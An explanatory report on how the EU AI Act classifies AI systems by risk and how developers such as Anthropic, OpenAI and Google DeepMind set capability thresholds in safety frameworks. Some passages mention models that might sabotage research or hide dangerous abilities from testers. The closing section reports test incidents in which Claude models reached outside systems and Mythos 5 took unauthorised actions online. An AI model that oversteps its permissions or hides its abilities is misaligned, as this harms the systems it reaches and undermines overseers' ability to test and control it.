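Providers, meaning companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, classify their own systems under the supervision of national authorities. The class depends largely on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The intended purpose doesn't include misuse, even if the provider could have foreseen it.

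Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the law into a questionnaire that goes through these steps:

1. Is it an AI system within the scope of the Act? The Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU, wherever the provider is, but exempts military systems and those made only for scientific research.
2. Does it do anything that the Act prohibits? The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools.
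3. Is it part of a regulated product? A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of one.
4. Does the Act list its use as sensitive? The listed uses include hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. They are high-risk unless an exception applies.
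5. Does an exception apply? A system with a listed use can escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people, by evaluating them from their personal data, can't use the exceptions.
6. Does it have transparency duties? A chatbot must make clear that it is an AI, and providers of systems that generate text or images must mark the output in a form that computers can detect. High-risk systems can have these duties too.

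A system that meets none of these conditions has almost no duties under the Act. This is how the steps seem to apply to three of the earlier examples:

| | Shop chatbot | Hiring screen | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | No | Only if it infers emotions | No |
| Part of a regulated product | No | No | Probably not |
| Listed use | No | Yes | Yes, if it is a safety component |
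| Exception | Not needed | No, if it evaluates applicants | Possible if its task is narrow |
| Transparency duties | Yes | If it talks to applicants or generates text | Probably not |
| Result | Transparency duties only | High-risk | High-risk or almost unregulated |

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, a recruitment tool can be high-risk under the draft guidelines even if it only supports a human recruiter. But the guidelines exempt a tool that organises the information in CVs to make them easier to search. The same model could do both jobs. The distinction makes sense because the two tools affect the outcome to different degrees. If a system ranks 500 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, the system has in effect rejected 480 people, even though the recruiter formally decides whom to hire.

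The grid controller is harder to classify, because the Act lists only *safety components* in the supply of electricity. The definition adopted in 2024 includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover the controller. But an explanatory note at the start of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A program that disconnects an overheating line fits this description, but a controller that does all the routine switching may not, because the grid can't run without it. The controller's failure could do at least as much damage.

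None of the listed uses clearly covers the research agent, and an agent made only for scientific research may be outside the Act altogether. The Act's classes for systems therefore largely leave out this kind of use, although its separate rules for models may still apply. Anthropic thought a similar internal use of Mythos Preview important enough to write a long, separate risk assessment of it.

The Act also treats some regulated products differently from others. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act has only limited direct effect on motor vehicles, aircraft and trains, and leaves the requirements for AI to the laws on those products. The EU therefore regulates driverless cars, which worried more people in the British survey than any other use, mainly through vehicle law.

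### What a risk class leaves out

The EU AI Act's risk classes are based on legislators' general decisions about which uses are dangerous, not on estimates of how risky particular systems are. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) note in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but that there is no official method for calculating it.

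The Act puts a hiring screen that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants in the same class as one that wrongly rejects 2%, so an employer who replaces the first with the second still has a high-risk system. This is reasonable if the class is meant to identify which systems need checking, because nobody knows a system's error rate before checking it. But being in the same class doesn't mean the two screens are equally risky.

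Individual assessments matter more when a provider claims an exception, because the provider itself decides whether its system poses a significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies may engage in "risk hacking", for example by changing what they measure until a system appears to belong in a lower risk class. A startup has an obvious motive to do this if it could save €200,000.

### A separate rule for general-purpose models

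The Act also has rules for general-purpose models themselves. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, says that the Act regulates systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

Capability is hard to measure directly, so the legislators used the amount of training computation as a proxy. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a *systemic risk*, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

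For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is

training computation ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the threshold. If another developer finds a way to produce an equally capable model of the same size from half as much text, it needs only 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations and falls below the threshold.

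A model can also solve harder problems if it spends longer reasoning when someone uses it, and this adds nothing to the computation in training. The Act allows for some of these errors. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold lacks the relevant capabilities. (Developers' own safety frameworks usually test for dangerous abilities more directly.)

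Under the rule for models, the classification is the same in all four of the earlier settings, because they share a model. A shop's chatbot could therefore run on a model with systemic risk and still have only transparency duties as a system. The two classifications are compatible because one applies to the model and the other to the system, and they often put duties on different companies. If the shop switches to a more capable model, the chatbot stays in the same class, but the new model may be above the systemic-risk threshold when the old one was not.

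### Studies that counted high-risk systems

The first large attempts to apply the Act used drafts of it. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, classified 106 systems from a public library of examples. It rated 19 (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, while the other 42 (40%) were unclear. Depending on the unclear cases, the share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

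Uncertainty varied between business functions. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and one was unclear, whereas seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear. For power grids, the classifiers could not tell what counts as a safety component in a system spread over many places, or whether a component still counts if a backup would prevent harm when it fails. Some of these problems were in the draft law, so the 40% is a poor estimate of how many systems are unclear now.

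The 2026 study used the final Act and covered 628 startups with 2,451 uses of AI. A program collected descriptions of these uses from the web, five language models voted on the class of each, and two reviewers checked the results. The appliedAI Institute for Europe reported the class of each startup's riskiest use. It could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. None had a prohibited use. The high-risk share of all 628 startups would be 33.6% if all 69 unclassified startups were high-risk, and 22.6% if none were.

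In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The institute concludes that high-risk AI is more common than that among German startups, but its published figure doesn't show that the Commission was wrong, because it counts startups rather than applications and the average startup had about four uses. If each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of startups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴). The true share of uses may well be higher than 7%, because one startup's uses probably resemble each other. The institute also ignored the exceptions for systems without significant risk, and applying them would have moved some startups to a lower class.

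### What the 89.6% measures

The institute reports that its language-model tool gave 501 of the 559 startups the same class as the final label, an accuracy of 89.6%.

| Final label | Tool said high-risk | Tool said transparency duties | Tool said low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (142) | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties (147) | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk (270) | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The tool seems cautious. It missed none of the high-risk startups but classified 49 of the 270 low-risk ones as high-risk. Someone who relied on the tool alone would have concluded that 35% of the startups were high-risk instead of 25%.

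The two reviewers checked the labels separately, but both saw the tool's answer first. If both accepted it, it became the final label. If either objected, they discussed the case and chose the most reasonable class. The 89.6% is how often the reviewers kept the tool's answer, which may differ from how often people would have reached the same answer without seeing it. The institute did not report how often the two reviewers disagreed with each other.

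The reviewers changed 58 labels and moved 57 of them to a lower class. The tool may almost never underestimate a class, or reviewers may look harder for mistakes in labels that would impose expensive duties on a startup than in labels that would impose none. These figures also leave out the 69 startups that were too unclear to classify, which were probably the hardest cases.

The institute gives three examples of uses that it could not classify. One company's software analyses batteries, but the company's website didn't make clear whether the software has a safety function. Another company's software scans the news and may also generate text. A third company's software tracks people's movements in videos and might also be able to identify them. Lawyers who knew the missing facts might agree on all three, so these cases are not evidence that people read the law differently.

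Other examples in the study show only that a system's risk class depends on its use. Software that predicts when a machine needs repair may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, because the turbine is part of the energy supply. A program that plans shifts may be low-risk if it uses the expected number of customers, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. Everyone could classify these systems in the same way once they knew the use and the data.

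### Accuracy and agreement

Two other studies on similar subjects had different aims. Hanif and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, used a draft of the Act to test whether people without legal training could classify systems accurately. Schnitzer and colleagues regard the results as early evidence that they can. Hauer and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, also used an earlier version, but they classified systems themselves to estimate how widely the Act would apply. Their estimate therefore depends on their own classifications being right.

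Even a good accuracy test doesn't show how often people agree with each other. Suppose two people each classify 100 systems as high-risk or not, and each gets 80 right. They agree on all 100 if they make the same 20 mistakes, but on only 60 if they have no mistakes in common. Measuring accuracy also requires an answer key, and in a disputed case such as the grid controller, an answer marked wrong may just mean that someone disagreed with the person who wrote the key.

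Schnitzer and colleagues investigated why people find classification difficult. They had 78 employees of one very large company use their online questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of them classify systems from their own work, including one that estimates the voltage in parts of an electricity grid. The other 67 worked alone while the software recorded their clicks.

Many participants had trouble with the term "safety component". The AI Act defines it differently from some other EU laws, including the one on machinery, so an engineer who knows the machinery law could confidently give the wrong answer. Among the 67 participants who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with at least one question, and nine mentioned the question about regulated products. To answer it, they needed to know whether any of about 20 other laws required an independent assessment of their system. Five of the ten observed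 participants who later answered a questionnaire said they felt confident using the tool by themselves.

Several of the observed participants made a different mistake with the prohibited practices. They often chose the wrong class because they considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of what it was for. Considering misuse is sensible when estimating risk, since ignoring it would mean badly underestimating the danger of some systems, but it can lead people to answer a broader question than the law requires and so get the legal class wrong.

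William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes the Act's newest prohibition, a ban in force since 2 December 2026 on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make them and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An image generator for advertising could therefore be illegal because of what its users can do with it.

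Each employee in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues brought their own system, so the results can't show how often people disagree about the same use. Researchers could measure this with a noise audit, in which people separately classify the same written description of a grid controller. They could then add a fact, such as a backup that takes over if the controller fails, and ask for the class again. If nearly everyone gave one class before and another afterwards, that would show that the class depends on the circumstances, whereas a split over the same description would mean that people disagreed about the law.

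### What the draft guidelines settle

The Commission's draft guidelines, which it published on 19 May 2026, should reduce some of this disagreement. They include over 130 pages of examples, by WSGR Data Advisor's count. A system that grades university students is high-risk, but a similar system in a language-learning app is not if the results don't lead to a qualification. Predicting whether a particular person will become a victim of crime is high-risk, while predicting crime in a particular place is not. The Commission treats AI systems as a single system when one's output influences another's decisions, such as when an AI agent passes data to a system that ranks applicants.

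According to Mondaq, the guidelines also specify that only the AI Act's own definition of "safety component" counts when classifying regulated products, not the one in the machinery law. Someone still has to judge whether a particular component meets the Act's definition.

People can classify a case directly if it closely resembles an example, but otherwise they have to reason by analogy. Suppose a company uses an AI system to grade an internal training course and promotes only employees who pass. Like the language app, the course gives no recognised qualification, but its grade affects people's careers, as a university grade does. The similarity to the university is more important because the grade decides who gets an opportunity, and the Act separately lists decisions about promotion as a sensitive use. Someone who matches surface features might choose the app as the closer example because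 both involve informal learning.

For general-purpose systems, the risk class depends on how the provider presents them. If a provider advertises an assistant for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising encourages them.

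OpenAI requires human review for high-stakes actions in employment, but this would probably not count as excluding high-risk uses, since review alone doesn't take a hiring tool out of the high-risk class. If a provider properly excludes hiring and an employer uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the employer may take on the provider's duties.

Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitral institutions, which administer private settlements of legal disputes, warned that the draft could impose duties on the wrong people. They were more concerned about whether the institution or the arbitrators should answer for the use of AI than about how risky the AI is.

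The guidelines were apparently still a draft in late 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them draft guidance on 12 November. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for the final version. That version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission has already finished its separate guidelines on transparency, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026).

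The main rules apply from these dates:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| The first eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of output by generative systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on generating intimate images without consent and images of child sexual abuse | 2 December 2026 |
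| High-risk systems with a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The EU used an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the last two dates, partly because the technical standards were late. Until the new dates, courts will have few occasions to decide whether something like the grid controller is a safety component.

Because of the Act's starting dates, two systems with the same use and risk can also face different duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring screen in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that apply to a competitor who launches an equally risky one in January 2028. The older screen is no safer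 for applicants, though the EU may have good reasons not to make companies redesign products that customers already use.

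## How AI developers set danger thresholds

The EU classifies the risk of a hiring screen mainly by its use, whereas AI developers mostly choose safeguards according to what a model can do. They set out their rules in *safety frameworks*, published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Most frameworks contain *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the developer should strengthen its safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found such thresholds in nine of 12 published policies, and conditions for halting development in eight.

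### From a test result to a safeguard

Developers can't wait for a disaster to show that a model is dangerous, so they have to act on tests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe what a complete framework would require of a developer:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, as a probability and severity of harm.
2. Work out how a model could cause the harm, and choose something measurable that would give warning of it, such as a test score.
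3. Set the score at which to act, leaving a safety margin.
4. Decide in advance which safeguards that score calls for, and how well they must work.
5. Pause development or release if the safeguards fall short.

Suppose a developer thinks a model would be dangerous if it could complete half of a set of hacking tasks. It might decide to require safeguards at 30%, in case the tests understate what skilled users could get the model to do. A model that scores 35% would then need, say, a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests. If the filter stops only 95%, five times as many harmful requests get through as the developer allowed for, so it has to delay the release.

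The safety margin is hard to choose. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, required a margin based on a sixfold increase in a model's effective computing power. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped this figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Staff instead had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold. People are more likely to disagree about such an argument than about a test score.

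### What AI Safety Levels took from biology laboratories

Anthropic modelled its first framework loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment in American laboratory guidance. At level 1, staff work at an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they handle organisms such as the Ebola virus in sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) likewise required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company also promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

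The comparison carried over the sensible idea that containment should match the danger and be ready before it arrives. But it left out biologists' distinction between the organism and the laboratory. The same organism can need different levels of containment for different work. American laboratories, for instance, may handle some samples from tuberculosis patients at level 2 but need level 3 to grow the bacteria. Anthropic at first used "ASL" for both models and their safeguards. In 2024 it limited the term to safeguards, which is closer to how biologists use their levels.

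Other differences between biological laboratories and AI developers were harder to address. Biologists usually know which organism they have and can consult records of the infections it has caused, while a developer has to discover what a new model can do, and that changes if someone gives the model better tools or more time. A laboratory also tries to contain its organisms, while a developer usually wants millions of people to use its model. Protecting a model's weights against theft resembles laboratory containment, but filtering a model's answers to customers has no real counterpart in a laboratory.

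A single scale of levels also makes sense only if more danger calls for more of the same protection. This is roughly true in biological laboratories, where better seals and airflow help against most organisms. Anthropic found in 2025 that two of its thresholds called for protection against quite different threats. It worried mainly that many users would get around the model's restrictions on weapons. For automated research, the worry was that the model itself would sabotage the company's work, which stronger security against theft does little to prevent.

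Anthropic also noted in 2025 that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. By version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, it had concluded that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. It now uses "ASL" only for protections it already has, and asks what a developer would have to argue to show that a more capable model is safe.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

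The current policy has four thresholds. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It meets the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The third concerns AI systems that might carry out sabotage, and the fourth AI that automates research.

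Some of these thresholds depend on how a model is used as well as on its capability. The sabotage threshold covers only systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore meet it as a research agent inside an AI company but not as a shop's chatbot. The difference is warranted because the chatbot has much less to sabotage.

For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. For the first threshold, its own plans include filters, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security for the model weights. The industry recommendations are more demanding at the higher thresholds, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. It commits to delaying a model that meets the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon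 have one, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched.

The same model could therefore be delayed in one year and released in another, depending on what other companies are doing. Anthropic reasons that society faces the combined risk from all developers, and that a careful company that stops may leave development to careless ones. This is a relevant difference between the cases, but every developer can use the same argument. If five companies each create an independent 1% chance of disaster, the total is 4.9%. Each can truthfully say the total would still be 3.9% if it withdrew, and if all five reason this way, none will stop. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

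### The threshold for automated research

It can be difficult to decide whether a developer has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's research threshold shows. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider it met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and AI's contribution to research is a plausible reason.

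Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve as much in a year as a ninefold increase in computing power would allow, then at double the rate a year's improvement would match an 81-fold increase (9²), not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice as much research may not produce twice as much progress.

Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026. The July revision covers a case where AI greatly speeds up research but everything else slows down. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research at two companies. Without AI, the first would have progressed at its normal rate and the second at half its normal rate. With AI, the first progresses at twice its normal rate and the second at its normal rate, so only the first crosses the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady overall trend gives less reason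 to expect runaway acceleration. This is a reasonable choice for a warning about runaway progress, although the two companies might have equally capable models.

People have disagreed about when Anthropic crossed this line. In February 2026, under an earlier definition, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR later examined the company's mid-July models with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

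The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The best estimate is just below double, but the interval extends well above that. The policy uses a slightly different baseline, the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping before October 2025, the ratio to the policy's baseline could be higher.

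*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November that appear inconsistent about whether the threshold had been met. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. In a filing for its sale of shares a day later, Anthropic announced that the company had met it, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

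Zinner points out that both can be true, since one document concerns a single model and the other concerns the company. The policy allows for this by counting progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. Elsewhere, though, it calls a model "highly capable" if the model itself crosses the research threshold, and requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers such a model. If the company crosses the threshold because of models it has yet to build, it isn't clear which existing model, if any, becomes highly capable, so a threshold that applies to both models and companies needs a rule for how one crossing it affects the status of the other.

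### Two kinds of threshold for hacking

Thresholds are even harder to compare between companies. Anterola and colleagues compared the cybersecurity thresholds of three developers, using OpenAI's framework from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from February 2026.

| Developer and level | What the threshold requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cybersecurity threshold | None |
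| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Outcome |
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Capability |

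Google DeepMind's threshold is an *outcome threshold*, a level of expected harm at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's two thresholds depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold seem to concern roughly the same danger, but a model can meet OpenAI's without meeting Google DeepMind's. A model that can automate a whole attack has that ability even on a computer that nobody else can reach, but the harm it adds also depends on who can use it, how often they attack and how well their targets defend themselves.

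The mismatch can go the other way. Suppose a model can't break into anything but writes excellent fraudulent emails, and criminals use it to send far more of them. Its total harm might be enormous, yet it would not meet a capability threshold that asked only about automated break-ins. (It might not meet Google DeepMind's threshold either, since that covers only high-impact attacks.)

Capability thresholds are easier to test before release, because testers can watch a model attempt an attack but can't observe what criminals will do in the future. Outcome thresholds, however, are closer to what people care about. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest using estimates of harm to set capability thresholds, rather than to decide directly whether to release a model.

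### Estimating the added harm

To put both kinds of threshold on one scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each type of attack:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the average harm from a success. They make the same calculation for a world without AI, subtract the result, and add up the differences for all types of attack. Then they multiply by a number for the *release condition*, the form of access that people have to the model:

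added harm = *s* × (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the worlds with and without AI. The multiplier *s* is 1 for a public interface. It is lower if only vetted customers have access, and can be higher for downloadable weights, because users can copy the weights and remove the safeguards.

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm, for a total of $20 million. With AI, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, so the total rises by $25 million to $45 million. The extra attempts alone would add $10 million, as would the higher success rate alone. The remaining $5 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding at the higher rate.

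AI could raise an attack's probability of success from 2% to 3% without helping much at any one stage. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for the stages. If there are four stages, making success at each about 11% more likely is enough to produce this increase.

Suppose the multipliers are 0.2 for vetted customers, 1 for a public interface and 3 for downloadable weights, and the developer's outcome threshold is $50 million.

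| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm | Crosses the outcome threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers | 0.2 | $5 million | No |
| Public interface | 1 | $25 million | No |
| Downloadable weights | 3 | $75 million | Yes |

The model is the same in all three rows. If it can automate an attack from start to finish, it meets a capability threshold for that ability in every row, but it meets the outcome threshold only in the last.

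The multiplier must apply only to the harm that AI adds. Multiplying the full $45 million of harm in the world with AI by 0.2 would give $9 million for vetted customers, which is less than the $20 million of harm without any AI. This would imply that restricting access to a model also stops criminals who had never used one.

A single multiplier is a simplification. Vetting customers may stop nearly all amateurs but only some spies, because spies can set up a respectable company or steal a customer's password. The fuller version of the equation allows a different multiplier for each type of attack. It can also represent benefits to defenders, which could make *P*₁ smaller than *P*₀.

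### How much the estimates depend on assumptions

The verdict in the worked example is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. If each successful attack did $2.5 million of harm instead of $1 million, the public interface would add $62.5 million and cross the threshold too. Anterola and colleagues call their parameter values illustrative and are least sure of the multipliers for release conditions.

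They start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using their central assumptions, they calculate that a developer would have to cut people's effective access to about 1.5% of what a public interface allows to keep the added harm below $1 billion. This implies that releasing the model on a public interface would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. That figure scales with the starting estimate, so it would fall to about $13 billion at the low end of the interval. Both figures exceed the $1 billion benchmark, but whether a particular vetting scheme is good enough depends heavily on the assumptions.

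The $1 billion figure comes from Californian law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimates are annual totals for many attacks. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use the figure only as a rough guide. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

One proposed minimum capability threshold for hacking doesn't rely on the dollar estimates. It uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps but never finished the attack in ten attempts. Two models from April did finish it, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. Under the proposal, a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero.

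Models do better on these tests when they can produce more text as they work, with no sign yet of a limit, so Anterola and colleagues fix the amount of text in advance. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. However, with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single success is always enough to meet this requirement. After one success in ten attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.25%. Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the testers make. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of ten attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all 50 if it is given that many.

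### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria to assess how much they commit companies to do. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how much harm that meant. An outcome threshold is of little use without such a definition, because two people could agree that a model would add $75 million of harm and still disagree about whether this was severe. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks. Many did not commit to a pause, using phrases such as "may consider" instead.

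The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the scores rest on an analogy. A low score shows that a framework lacks many of those practices, which is evidence of poor safety only if the practices suit AI. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They also note that older industries learned gradually from accidents, which AI developers may be unable to do if an accident is irreversible, and that a model might hide dangerous abilities from its testers.

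Some practices probably transfer to AI better than others. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly because they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has a similar record for attackers who use advanced AI, so a precise limit on acceptable risk would be harder to apply. An internal audit doesn't need such a record because it checks whether staff followed the company's rules. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. These results are therefore more troubling than the low scores for numerical limits.

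Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among the 12 companies on every criterion. This partly answers the objection that the benchmark is unrealistic, because at least one AI company had already made each of the commitments behind that score. However, the scores measure what companies have written rather than what they do, so a company could raise its score by improving its document without testing its models any more carefully.

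### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the release is a good test of whether safeguards are consistent. Fable 5, the public version, filters cybersecurity requests, so someone could reasonably rate its misuse risk lower than that of Mythos 5.

The filter does not justify every difference in treatment, because it works only while users have to go through Anthropic's servers. Someone who stole the weights would get the same file under either name, so protection against theft should be equally strong for both.

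Anthropic later tested how much access rules change what a single model will do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a programme that offers security professionals three levels of access. The highest is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten hacking challenges and let it try each five times under different safeguards.

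| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Approved defenders | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Approved teams that simulate attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model's underlying ability was presumably the same throughout, but its success rate went from 0% to 68%. Whether the higher rate is acceptable depends on who the approved users are. If 50 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, approving the attack-simulation teams would add less misuse than general access does, provided that they included fewer than one-eleventh as many malicious users as the public. Serious vetting should easily achieve that. But criminals who keep rewording their requests may succeed more often than the test suggests, and a stolen account would give an outsider the 68% success rate.

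The safeguards therefore seem to match the risks fairly well in this case, but Anthropic's framework did not determine them. Version 3.4 still has no threshold for hacking. This omission may be coherent, because the policy covers only the most extreme catastrophes, such as threats to human existence, and leaves lesser harms to other rules. But an outsider still could not predict from the thresholds how good at hacking the next model must be before Anthropic restricts it.

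### Models that reached outside systems during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and other systems during security tests. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the company blamed a set-up mistake in a test environment run by a third party. It stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access.

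A faulty set-up can explain how a model got out, but not why it then used other systems without permission. The British case makes this clearer because the testers had deliberately provided internet access. If the set-up was the only problem, Anthropic needed to fix its tests. But if the models were also too willing to exceed their instructions, this could matter wherever they had wide access, including inside the company.

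The equation for added harm would have missed these incidents because it counts attempts by people who misuse a model, and there were none. A model available only to testers would have a multiplier close to zero, so its added harm would also be close to zero, however many outside systems it reached. Anterola and colleagues designed the equation for misuse, so this isn't a mistake, but anyone who used it as a complete measure of risk would wrongly conclude that an unreleased model was safe.

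Anthropic's policy partly covers internal use. It requires risk reports every three to six months, which must include internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. If such a model appears between reports, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the risk. The policy has no specific rule for isolating models during tests. Version 2.0, from 2024, required access controls and monitoring during safety testing, but as part of a standard aimed mainly at misuse by people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on isolating models during training and tests and on reviewing them before internal use. These sections describe the company's practices, which it can change more easily than its policy.

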